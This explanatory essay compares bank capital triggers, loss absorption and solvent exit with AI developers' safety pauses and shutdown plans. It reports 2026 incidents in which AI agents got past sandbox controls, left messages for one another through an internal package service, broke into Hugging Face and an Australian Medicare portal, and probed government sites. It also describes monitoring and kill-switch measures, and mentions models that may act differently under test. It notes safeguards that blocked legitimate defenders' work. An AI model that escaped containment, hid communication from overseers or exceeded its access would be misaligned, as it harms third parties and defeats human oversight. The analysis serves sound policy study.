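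On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Together, these withdrawals would have exceeded four-fifths of its deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. In 2008, Washington Mutual, still the largest US bank to fail, lost $16.7 billion of deposits in its last ten days. A rule that gives supervisors 90 days is little use against withdrawals on this scale. California's regulator could act only because the law also allows a bank to be closed on other grounds, including an inability to pay depositors.

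Supervisors had foreseen some of the trouble. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory criticisms, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April. Such criticisms normally come with a deadline for fixing the problem, but supervisors did not automatically have to intervene if the bank missed it.

Credit Suisse, a global Swiss bank, collapsed more slowly. It reported common equity of 14.1 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, although customer deposits had fallen by 138 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of that year. On 15 March 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, UBS agreed to buy it in a deal the government had arranged. The authorities had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but decided not to use it.

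In both cases the ratio was precise but measured the wrong thing, or measured it too late. The US Government Accountability Office had already studied the bank failures that followed the financial crisis and concluded in 2011 that capital tends to fall late, after other signs of trouble have appeared. So it would be unfair to reject a safety trigger for AI just because it would sometimes miss danger. Banks still have an advantage, because when depositors demand more cash than a bank can find, nobody can seriously dispute that it is in trouble, and an outside authority already has the power to close it.

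### Danger that builds in good times

Banks also become riskier when business is good. Claudio Borio, an economist who spent much of his career at the Bank for International Settlements, calls this the "paradox of financial instability" because the financial system looks strongest when it is most fragile. In a property boom, rising prices make loans secured on houses look safe. Few borrowers default, since anyone in difficulty can sell at a profit or borrow more. Banks report good profits, set aside little for losses and lend more, which pushes prices higher. When prices fall, this process reverses, and the loans that looked safest may fail.

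Silicon Valley Bank's deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021 as technology companies banked the money they had raised from investors. The bank bought many of its long-term bonds with those deposits.

Borio's paradox weakens the original claim, because danger can grow with success in banking too. But a bank that has made bad loans in a boom does most of its damage once it runs short of money, so financial distress is a reasonable, if late, signal to start the plan. An AI model could do its damage while the developer's finances were still excellent, and no later financial event would reliably mark when someone should have stopped it.

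Bank regulators use a separate tool from the living will to deal with booms. Under Basel III, national authorities can impose a countercyclical buffer, extra capital normally worth up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, which banks build up while lending grows quickly and can draw on in a downturn. To set its size, officials start from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is total borrowing by households and businesses as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that percentage. The Basel guide suggests no buffer for a gap of 2 percentage points or less and the full 2.5 percent for a gap of 10 or more, rising linearly in between. If borrowing is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150, the gap is 6 points, halfway between 2 and 10, so the suggested buffer is half of 2.5 percent, or 1.25 percent.

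Officials can depart from the guide, and in the United States they have been reluctant to use the buffer. The Federal Reserve adopted its framework for setting the buffer in 2016 but had never raised the buffer above zero by the time Silicon Valley Bank failed.

Mehta proposes an AI counterpart to the credit gap, the Capability Surge Index. It would track how quickly the leading developers' combined scores were rising. Each score would be the product of computing power, autonomy and reach, as in the earlier example of the research agent. If the combined score rose from 2.0 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ over a quarter, the increase would be 30 percent. The index would also include two faster signals: models crossing danger thresholds that officials had announced beforehand, and the rate of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly, but they could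 decide how far to tighten controls. A single alarming test result could trigger tighter controls at once.

Mehta concedes that the index alone cannot distinguish a genuine acceleration across the industry from companies racing each other or ideas spreading between them. The credit gap similarly cannot separate a reckless boom from healthy growth in lending. Mehta sees either measure as useful because officials have to give reasons for what they do. Mehta also expects rules that relax in quiet periods to survive changes of government better than rules that only tighten. Because developers might rush to pass a milestone before the stricter controls arrived, or hide their progress, Mehta would raise the requirements gradually.

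The index also has an arithmetic weakness, because Mehta scores autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every developer's models became twice as autonomous in the same quarter, their relative scores would not change, and the combined total would rise only if they had also used more computing power. Officials would then have to rely on the two faster signals to detect the surge. They would also have no series of past AI disasters against which to test the index, whereas economists favoured the credit gap because it had widened before many earlier banking crises.

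Even a well-designed index would, like the countercyclical buffer, only guide industry-wide requirements. Officials could use it to decide when to demand more testing from the whole industry, but they would need evidence about a particular model to decide whether to stop it.

### What stopped work at OpenAI in 2026

Many developers have promised to stop on such evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are in place. Like a capital ratio, this condition compares a danger with the protection against it. But a bank's losses and capital are both measured in dollars, while a model's hacking skill and the strength of its safeguards have no common unit.

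In 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work several times. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

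The trouble began in early July with a cybersecurity evaluation. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They used an internal service for storing software packages to leave messages for one another and get online, and they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff began treating the models' activity as a security incident on 5 July, after the service became unstable and stopped working. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and let them resume case by case.

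A second warning came from tests of Astra, a model still in development. It did so well in coding and cybersecurity evaluations that on 6 August OpenAI decided it could not rule out the Critical level. In the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that level means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Acting before there was proof that the model had reached the Critical level is more cautious than the rule for banks, where supervisors need a measured ratio before the 90 days begin.

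On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the July break-in and the Astra results as the reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and product work continued. OpenAI also set a rule that when an activity triggers one of the most serious security alerts, staff should pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

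Anthropic reached a different view about its own models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it held that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies had different models and evidence, so they may both have been right, but there was no shared standard that an outsider could use to check.

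By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for the model's release. In this respect the threshold worked like one of the middle capital categories, which let a bank keep operating under conditions, and unlike the 2 percent line, which normally ends the bank's independence.

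The next halt followed a smaller breach. On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in a training exercise found a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. If this was one of the most serious alerts, they took much longer than August's 30-minute rule allowed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two more barriers.

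The first public account was somewhat different. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the halt hours after the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition left the company to decide when it was confident enough, whereas a bank's owners know what ratio they must restore.

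While that pause was under way, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay a day before its annual conference for software developers, when lacking a new model was awkward. This is some evidence that safety findings can override commercial interest, at least enough to delay a release.

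OpenAI made all these decisions itself. Anthropic also chose to delay a training run in November, whereas the withdrawal of a model in June followed a government order. OpenAI's evidence came from security breaches, capability tests and staff concerns about a model's behaviour, none of which was a sign of financial trouble. Safety triggers can therefore work, at least in the sense that people sometimes stop because of them.

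If OpenAI had relied on the Critical threshold alone, the July break-in would have happened before any model reached it. The main model in the break-in was an unreleased one about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Astra, the first model to reach Critical, took no part.

OpenAI has since made some of its triggers more automatic. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage from training to release. If monitoring software detects a research model reaching the internet, the job now stops without waiting for a person. A central control can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This control works through the system that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher remembering to include a stop function.

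These are the closest AI counterparts so far to a fixed capital threshold, but they cover a narrow event. A model either has or has not connected to the internet. It is harder to judge whether a model is too deceptive to release or too skilled at hacking for training to continue, and staff would have to rely mostly on tests.

### Why test results are weaker evidence than accounts

An auditor can check a bank's records against someone else's. If the bank claims to have $2 billion on deposit at another bank, the auditor can ask the other bank. Accounting standards limit how the bank may value its loans, and managers who lie about those values can go to prison. An AI model has no second set of records to check against. The developer often chooses the tests, and two competent teams may choose different ones.

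Tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model that breaks into a secure system once has the ability, but a failure may be due to a lack of skill, poor instructions from the testers or the wrong tools. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

Testing can miss rare behaviour even when the model behaves naturally. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 independent tasks and see no unauthorised action. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The testers therefore cannot confidently exclude any rate below 0.3 percent, and a model with that rate would take about 3,000 unauthorised actions in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that customers will use the model much as the testers did.

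Outside testers have a further handicap because developers often give them less access. Under Mehta's formula for testing hours, a team that spent 500 hours testing a model with only an ordinary customer's access would get credit for at most 100.

Silicon Valley Bank's auditor approved its accounts two weeks before the bank collapsed. But the notes to those accounts disclosed the loss on its bonds, so anyone who doubted the reported capital ratio could subtract the loss from capital and recalculate it. An outsider who doubts an AI developer's test results usually has no equivalent figure to work from.

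A logged security breach is much better evidence than a test. The agent's message to the outside chatbot left a record that other people could check, and nobody had to guess what the agent might do in future. A breach resembles a bank's missed payment in that sense. But something has already gone wrong by the time a breach is logged, so a breach makes a good trigger only if small breaches usually come before large ones.

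OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer instead. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and training would not continue if the documentation were inadequate. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require, but OpenAI regards that standard as a goal to work towards. This approach would help when tests are inconclusive, though someone would still have to judge whether the argument was good enough.

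### What would settle whether a usable trigger exists

For a trigger to be usable, the developer must write it down before the event, and people who do not profit from continuing must be able to check it. It must come early enough to prevent serious harm, without causing so many false alarms that managers learn to ignore it. Whether any safety measure can meet these requirements is mostly an empirical question, and researchers could answer much of it without waiting for a disaster.

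A first experiment could check how reliably testers detect dangerous models. One group would train several models to have a dangerous skill and hide it, then mix them with harmless ones. A second group, not knowing which were which, would apply a developer's usual tests. If the second group missed many of the dangerous models, a threshold based on those tests would not be a safe trigger. Two teams could also test the same frontier model separately. If only one team rated it Critical, the threshold would depend too heavily on who did the testing.

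Smaller incidents could show whether the warnings come in time. Suppose developers recorded 40 cases in which an agent got past a security barrier, and a trigger set beforehand had given warning in 34 of them. Regulators could then ask what the other six had in common, and how many warnings were not followed by a breach. Prompt corrective action has this kind of record because so many small banks have failed, and the Government Accountability Office used such a record to conclude that capital falls too late to give timely warning.

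The hardest thing to learn is whether a developer will stop when its trigger is met, even if stopping is expensive. OpenAI has called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which would make it harder for a company to adjust its own threshold when convenient. The 2026 pauses are encouraging, but outsiders know about them because OpenAI announced them. Nobody outside the industry knows how often a developer has seen similar evidence and carried on. To find out, regulators would need a log of every time a model crossed a threshold, including the times when work continued.

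## Financial losses compared with physical and irreversible harm

Any trigger may come too late, so a plan also has to deal with damage that has already begun. This is easier for banks because their losses start as sums of money. Accountants can count them, contracts can specify in advance which investors will bear them, and insurers can spread them across many firms. A central bank can lend cash in the meantime. If an AI model kills people or escapes its developer's control, most of these arrangements help less, and some do not help at all.

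### How a bank's investors absorb a loss

Regulators require the largest bank groups to maintain loss-absorbing capacity, which is used in a fixed order. Shareholders lose their money first. If that is not enough, the authorities can cancel certain long-term debts or convert them into shares.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets. Depositors supplied $80 billion of its funding, holders of convertible debt $10 billion and shareholders $10 billion. Borrowers then default, and the bank loses $14 billion. The table shows this example in billions of dollars.

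| | Before the loss | After the loss | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 86 | 86 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Convertible debt | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shareholders' equity | 10 | −4 | 6 |

After the loss, the bank owes $4 billion more than it has. The authorities cancel the old shares and give the debt holders new ones in exchange for their claims. The bank now owes only the $80 billion of deposits, so the new shares are worth $6 billion. The old shareholders have lost $10 billion. The debt holders have swapped claims of $10 billion for shares worth $6 billion, so they have lost the other $4 billion. Depositors have lost nothing, and the bank has equity of about 7 percent of its assets without anyone putting in new money.

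If the bank had lost $22 billion, its investors' $20 billion would have run out. The deposit insurance fund or depositors with uninsured balances would have borne the remaining $2 billion.

In practice, a bank's losses can fall on investors in an unexpected order. When UBS bought Credit Suisse in 2023, the Swiss regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, while its shareholders still received about 3 billion. Bondholders sued.

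Absorbing a loss in this way also helps stop it from growing. Depositors have less reason to run if they know that investors will lose money before they do, and a bank that keeps its depositors can keep lending.

### What a lender of last resort does

A bank can have enough assets to cover its debts and still run out of cash. Suppose the bank in the example has $86 billion of assets left, including $5 billion in cash, and nervous depositors ask for $15 billion. It needs another $10 billion by the end of the day. If buyers will pay only 60 cents on the dollar for loans they have had no time to inspect, the bank must sell loans worth about $16.7 billion and take a loss of $6.7 billion. That loss exceeds its $6 billion of equity, so a bank that was solvent in the morning is now insolvent.

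A central bank can prevent this by acting as lender of last resort. It lends the bank $10 billion and takes perhaps $14 billion of the bank's loans as security. The bank pays its depositors, keeps its loans and repays the central bank once the panic has passed. The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic advice to lend freely to sound firms, on good security and at a high rate of interest.

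The central bank can give the bank time on an enormous scale because it creates the currency that depositors are asking for. It does not aim to take over the bank's losses. Mehta finds that AI has no such backstop. People responding to a harmful system that was spreading would be short of time and control, and no public body can create those at will.

### Deaths, leaked weights and systems out of control

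Loss absorption moves a loss from one group of people to another. In the example, investors lose money so that depositors do not. Nobody can transfer a death this way. If a company pays the victim's family, its investors' loss adds to the victim's loss instead of replacing it.

Some planning for financial losses still works when the harm is physical. US government departments put a money value on preventing a death, currently more than $13 million at the Department of Transportation, to decide how much to spend on safety. Courts can assign responsibility, and companies can buy insurance. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks, which did the job of a bank's loss-absorbing capacity as far as anything could. It also suspended its road tests for months, which protected other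 pedestrians as the settlement could not.

If model weights leak, the developer can count its own loss, such as what it spent on training. The harm to everyone else depends on what people do with the copies over the following years, which nobody can calculate on the day of the leak. A court could still make the developer pay later. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear power, where an operator with inadequate security remains liable for harm that third parties cause, and proposes that AI companies keep similar responsibility for misuse of their systems. But a victim would have to show which model the attacker had used, and payment would not recover the copies. The danger might fade if defenders fixed the weaknesses that the leaked model could exploit.

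When an AI system is out of its developer's control, the harm may continue while people are trying to measure it. If the system runs on a few rented computers, their owners can switch them off, and people can argue about compensation afterwards. If it has copied itself to machines that nobody has identified, there is no fixed date at which to total the losses. A bank's receiver has a much easier task, because it can take control at a particular hour on a Friday and work out who owned what at that moment. For an uncontrolled system, the most useful money is probably whatever the developer set aside beforehand for the people who have to find it and shut it down.

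### Physical, irreversible and too large to pay for

People often treat these three properties as if they always came together. The examples below show that they do not.

| Event | Physical? | Irreversible? | Larger than the firm can pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire destroys an empty data centre | Yes | No | Usually not |
| A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief publishes a model's weights | No | Yes | Depends on how people use them |
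| A large bank fails and causes a recession | Mostly not | Partly | Yes |
| An engineered virus causes a pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Physical damage is fairly easy to plan for financially, since insurers have covered fires and shipwrecks for centuries. Losses too large for one firm are harder, but bank regulators have experience with them and use convertible debt, industry levies and public credit. Regulators have much less to offer against irreversible harm, because bank resolution is built around losses that money can restore. A depositor who gets $50,000 back on Monday is almost exactly where they were on Friday.

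Developers writing a shutdown plan should therefore assess each property separately. A developer whose model might ruin customers' records needs backups and insurance. A developer whose model weights might leak needs to secure them beforehand, because no amount of insurance would undo a leak.

### The wider cost of banking crises

The contrast is weaker if a banking crisis also does lasting harm to people who never dealt with the failed banks. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2013 that the 2007–2009 crisis cost the United States between 40 and 90 percent of one year's output, or $6 trillion to $14 trillion. The range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on how quickly the economy would return to its earlier path. Even the low figure is more than twenty times the roughly $245 billion that the government put into banks.

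Much of that cost fell on workers who lost their jobs and businesses that lost customers or credit. Convertible debt would not have compensated them, because it covers only the bank's own losses.

The effect on health is less clear. Suicides rose in many countries after 2008, but the economist Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that US death rates fell more in places where unemployment rose more, partly because the air became cleaner. A financial crisis can contribute to individual deaths, but it may not raise the total.

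Banks can also cause serious harm that isn't financial, so the more important difference between banks and AI is how the harm spreads. In a banking crisis, much of it spreads through a shortage of money. For example, a bank stops lending, so an employer cannot pay wages and a family misses its rent. Governments can interrupt that sequence by supplying money early enough. Compensating people who are already ill would not stop an engineered virus from spreading, although money can buy vaccines and hospital beds.

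### Two break-ins and their repair

Two of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026 were closer to an ordinary burglary than to a pandemic. They harmed data and computer systems, and neither is known to have injured anyone.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and advised users to replace their access keys as a precaution. When it published this account on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's or partner's data.

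OpenAI later confirmed that, besides breaching Hugging Face, its models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). It said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and removed researchers' access to it, in effect withdrawing the model within the company.

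Most of the damage was repairable. Replacing a stolen credential makes it useless, and a company can rebuild a machine. But nothing Hugging Face does to its own machines can erase a copy of a dataset held elsewhere. According to an employee who helped write the technical report, whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulated the result. Hugging Face might have had much more to repair if the agent had run those commands for real.

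Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the full record of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's users build defences, so the $100 million is not an estimate of the damage.

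During the response, Hugging Face also needed a capable AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Its staff switched to a Chinese model with downloadable weights and finished in hours a task that would normally have taken days. Developers could agree in advance to give verified defenders emergency access to their best models. This would be a small counterpart to emergency lending because it would buy time, though it would not undo the harm.

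The breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent retrieved some non-public data, read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the government agency responsible that it had found no evidence the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

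OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the break-in, using an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. They were working on repairs by 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. Until then, anyone else who discovered the weakness might have been able to use it.

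Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the Medicare breach on 24 September. He said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Other government systems might also have been affected, according to The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026). By November the government was planning a dedicated AI regulator with power to impose significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

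Technicians could fix the portal and delete the test file. If the agent had copied patients' records and passed them on, those repairs would have protected future patients, but the copied records would have stayed exposed. A data breach can therefore be irreversible without being physical, and the two incidents came closer to irreversible harm than their modest costs suggest.

### Making the whole industry pay

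One reply to this contrast is that AI developers could build some loss-absorbing capacity of their own. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Companies that appear riskier by measures such as computing power and AI revenue would pay a larger share.

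The model is the insurance guaranty association. When an insurer in a US state becomes insolvent, the state's association collects money from other insurers and pays the failed insurer's customers' claims, usually up to a limit. Friedman also compares the risk-based shares with the premiums banks pay to the FDIC.

The proposal addresses what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem, that a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer could pay at most $300 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $10 trillion of damage. The average annual harm is $10 billion, but the company's average payment is only $300 million. A safety measure that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would prevent ten times its cost in average harm, but the company would spend more on it than it saved.

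If the other developers could pay $2.7 trillion between them, their average annual cost from this company's risk would be $2.7 billion, so they would have good reason to insist on the safety measure, or even to pay for it. Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and set up joint insurance schemes, as many large US law firms have done. The law might need to exempt this cooperation from antitrust rules.

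A company might take more risks if its competitors had to share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company pay until it has nothing left before anyone else contributes. But Friedman is not sure this is the best rule for AI, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to an important safety discovery, and less careful companies might acquire its staff and technology. The competitors could instead contribute earlier, with their money treated as a loan. This reasoning resembles the case for rescuing AIG in 2008, and it could give AI developers the same hope of rescue that living wills are meant to remove from banks.

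The scheme also has more practical weaknesses. Friedman acknowledges that it does nothing unless courts hold the first company liable. Competitors may also know too little about one another's unreleased models to monitor them well. And a catastrophe could make every developer poorer just as payment came due, if investors sold AI shares or governments ordered similar models offline. An AI fund would probably need public credit to cover the shortfall, as a large bank resolution might.

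The United States already has a similar arrangement for nuclear power. If a reactor accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, all operators contribute to a pool, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The law then caps their liability. Kierans and colleagues recognise that this can compensate victims quickly, but they point out that capping liability does not cap the damage an accident can cause.

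Shared liability has the same problem. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and the $3 trillion available in the invented example would cover less than a fifth of that. A larger fund would help survivors more but could not help those who had died. In the worst cases, there might be no working court to order payment.

The threat of a bill can still prevent harm if it makes companies careful, and Friedman presents the scheme as an addition to other rules. The threat works less well on a company that underestimates its own risk. In the example, if the other developers believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000, their expected bill would fall from $2.7 billion to $27 million a year, and the $1 billion safety measure would look like a waste of money. A government that wanted the measure adopted would have to require it directly.

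### What would show which kind of loss dominates

Most AI incidents could be repairable even if most of the harm is not. Suppose 999 incidents cost $1 million each to repair, and one more causes $100 billion of harm, mostly through deaths. The repairable incidents make up 99.9 percent of the total number but only about 1 percent of the harm. Someone who saw only those 999 would have reason to think that AI losses were much like a bank's.

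A better record would note how long each incident took to stop, what people could and could not restore, and how the total cost compared with the company's resources. It would also need to include incidents that companies found long afterwards, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. If the worst incident each year remained cheap and repairable while models became more capable, that would be some evidence for planning around compensation, though not conclusive, because a rare disaster might not have happened yet.

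Insurers could supply another kind of evidence, because they would have to put their own money behind an estimate. It would be informative if several offered large policies for AI catastrophes at prices developers could afford. If they excluded mass deaths or leaked weights, that would suggest they could not price those risks or did not expect to be able to pay the claims. Expert opinion is no substitute at present, because experts' estimates are too far apart for any insurer to set a premium from them. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused extinction at 5 percent, while a tenth put it at 25 percent or more.

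Developers could also test reversibility directly. An outside team could place harmless marked files in a developer's systems, copy some to other machines and ask the staff to find every copy. If the staff regularly missed a few, the developer should plan as if it could not recall leaked weights.

Investigators can also learn more from past incidents by asking what an agent could have done with its access. The July agents left Hugging Face's public models alone. If their access allowed them to alter models that thousands of other companies download, the incident was a near miss for a much larger and less reversible harm, and the repair bill would greatly understate the danger.

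## Keeping a bank's services running compared with switching a model off

Bank resolution aims to keep payment and deposit services running, even under new owners and managers. A developer that withdraws a model because it is dangerous wants to stop the service, so transferring the model to a new owner who keeps it answering requests would not achieve this.

Switching a model off can still do harm, because customers may depend on it much as depositors depend on a bank. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt machines and software, describes the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press but which can injure riders if pressed without cause. Operators of a chemical plant have to shut it down in sequence. Similarly, cutting off an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one.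 The European Union's AI Act therefore requires that people can bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", though Perez finds that the law rarely specifies what counts as one.

### Why a sale may not remove the danger

The usual remedy for a failed bank is a quick sale to a healthy one. Suppose a failed bank owes its depositors $80 million and has assets worth $76 million. The FDIC pays a well-capitalized buyer $4 million to take on both. The deposits are safe as soon as the deal closes, because the danger came from the failed bank owing the money, and now the buyer owes it.

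A model's abilities do not depend on who owns it. If a rival bought the developer in the earlier virus example and copied the model weights to its own data centre, the model could still give the same dangerous help. The sale may even increase the risk, because thieves would have a second place to steal the weights from, and some of the seller's safeguards may be separate programs that the buyer has to install or rebuild.

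Selling a model could help if the danger comes from the seller's weaknesses. For example, a developer that can no longer pay its security staff might reduce the risk by selling the model's weights to a company that protects them better. Anyone arranging a sale for safety reasons therefore has to know whether the danger comes from the model itself or from how its owner protects it.

Part of the bank remedy carries over. Just as the FDIC can separate deposits from bad loans, a developer could move its customers to another model and leave the dangerous one switched off. In the earlier example, an older version or a competitor's model would sort the hospital group's referrals. This works only if the replacement is good enough for the job and does not have the same fault.

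### Small banks that plan to stop

Some bank plans do aim to stop a bank's activities. Since 1 October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has expected smaller UK banks to prepare for a "solvent exit". The PRA's *Solvent exit planning for non-systemic banks and building societies* (2024) defines this as ending the activities the PRA regulates while paying every debt as it falls due. The bank must repay all its deposits or transfer them to another bank, and it then gives up its permission to take deposits.

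The Prudential Regulation Authority's response to comments on the draft rules, *PS5/24* (2024), separates solvent exit planning from recovery planning, which aims to keep the bank in business. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, places solvent exit between recovery and resolution.

A bank might exit for non-financial reasons, such as a serious governance failure or the loss of essential computer systems with no sign of recovering them. A healthy bank might also exit because it prefers another line of business.

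Every bank covered by the rules writes a solvent exit analysis, however unlikely an exit seems. It sets out the actions needed and how long each would take, the signs that managers should begin, and the obstacles they might meet. It also estimates the money and staff required, names an accountable executive, and explains how the bank would tell depositors without starting a run. The bank updates the analysis at least every three years and gives it to the PRA on request. The PRA declined to supply a template, partly because it did not want banks to treat the work as form-filling.

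If an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, managers turn the analysis into a detailed execution plan, which the board has to challenge and approve. They inform the PRA when they decide to start. As they sell assets and return deposits, they keep checking whether the money will last, and if it will not, they have to consider insolvency proceedings. Finally, they ask the PRA to remove the bank's permission.

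Timing matters because leaving the market is expensive. Suppose a small bank has £100 million in cash, £400 million in loans and £450 million in deposits. It expects to sell the loans for £372 million, 7 percent less than their recorded value, giving it £472 million in total. After repaying depositors it has £22 million, enough to cover £12 million of redundancy pay, contract penalties and professional fees. If it had first spent £15 million of its cash trying to save the business, it would have ended £5 million short. The PRA therefore wants indicators that give warning while the bank can still afford to leave, but it does not treat them as automatic triggers. It also warns that a plan may be unrealistic if it relies heavily on finding a willing buyer.

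This kind of planned exit resembles an AI developer's decision to retire a model much more closely than a living will does. Managers choose to stop, perhaps for reasons unrelated to money, and they are expected to act while they still control events. Several of the PRA's obstacles clearly apply to retiring a model too. Key staff may leave before the work is finished, and some customers may be unable to find another provider. A developer could offer extra pay to keep the engineers who know where every copy of the model runs until the shutdown is complete, and list in advance the customers who would need the most help.

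The comparison is weaker on speed. One respondent told the PRA that a bank could not transfer its deposits in less than six months, and the PRA accepts that solvent exit may not suit a bank that is failing fast. A bank may even keep accepting deposits during its exit, whereas a developer might have to cut off access to a dangerous model within a day. A bank's exit is also complete once it has repaid all its depositors, but a dangerous model's stored weights remain dangerous after customers stop using it.

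### The order of 12 June 2026

The best-documented case of a sudden stop involved two Anthropic models, three days after their release. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests.

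At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to stop all access to the two models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

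The legal basis was export control law, under which the Commerce Department can send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

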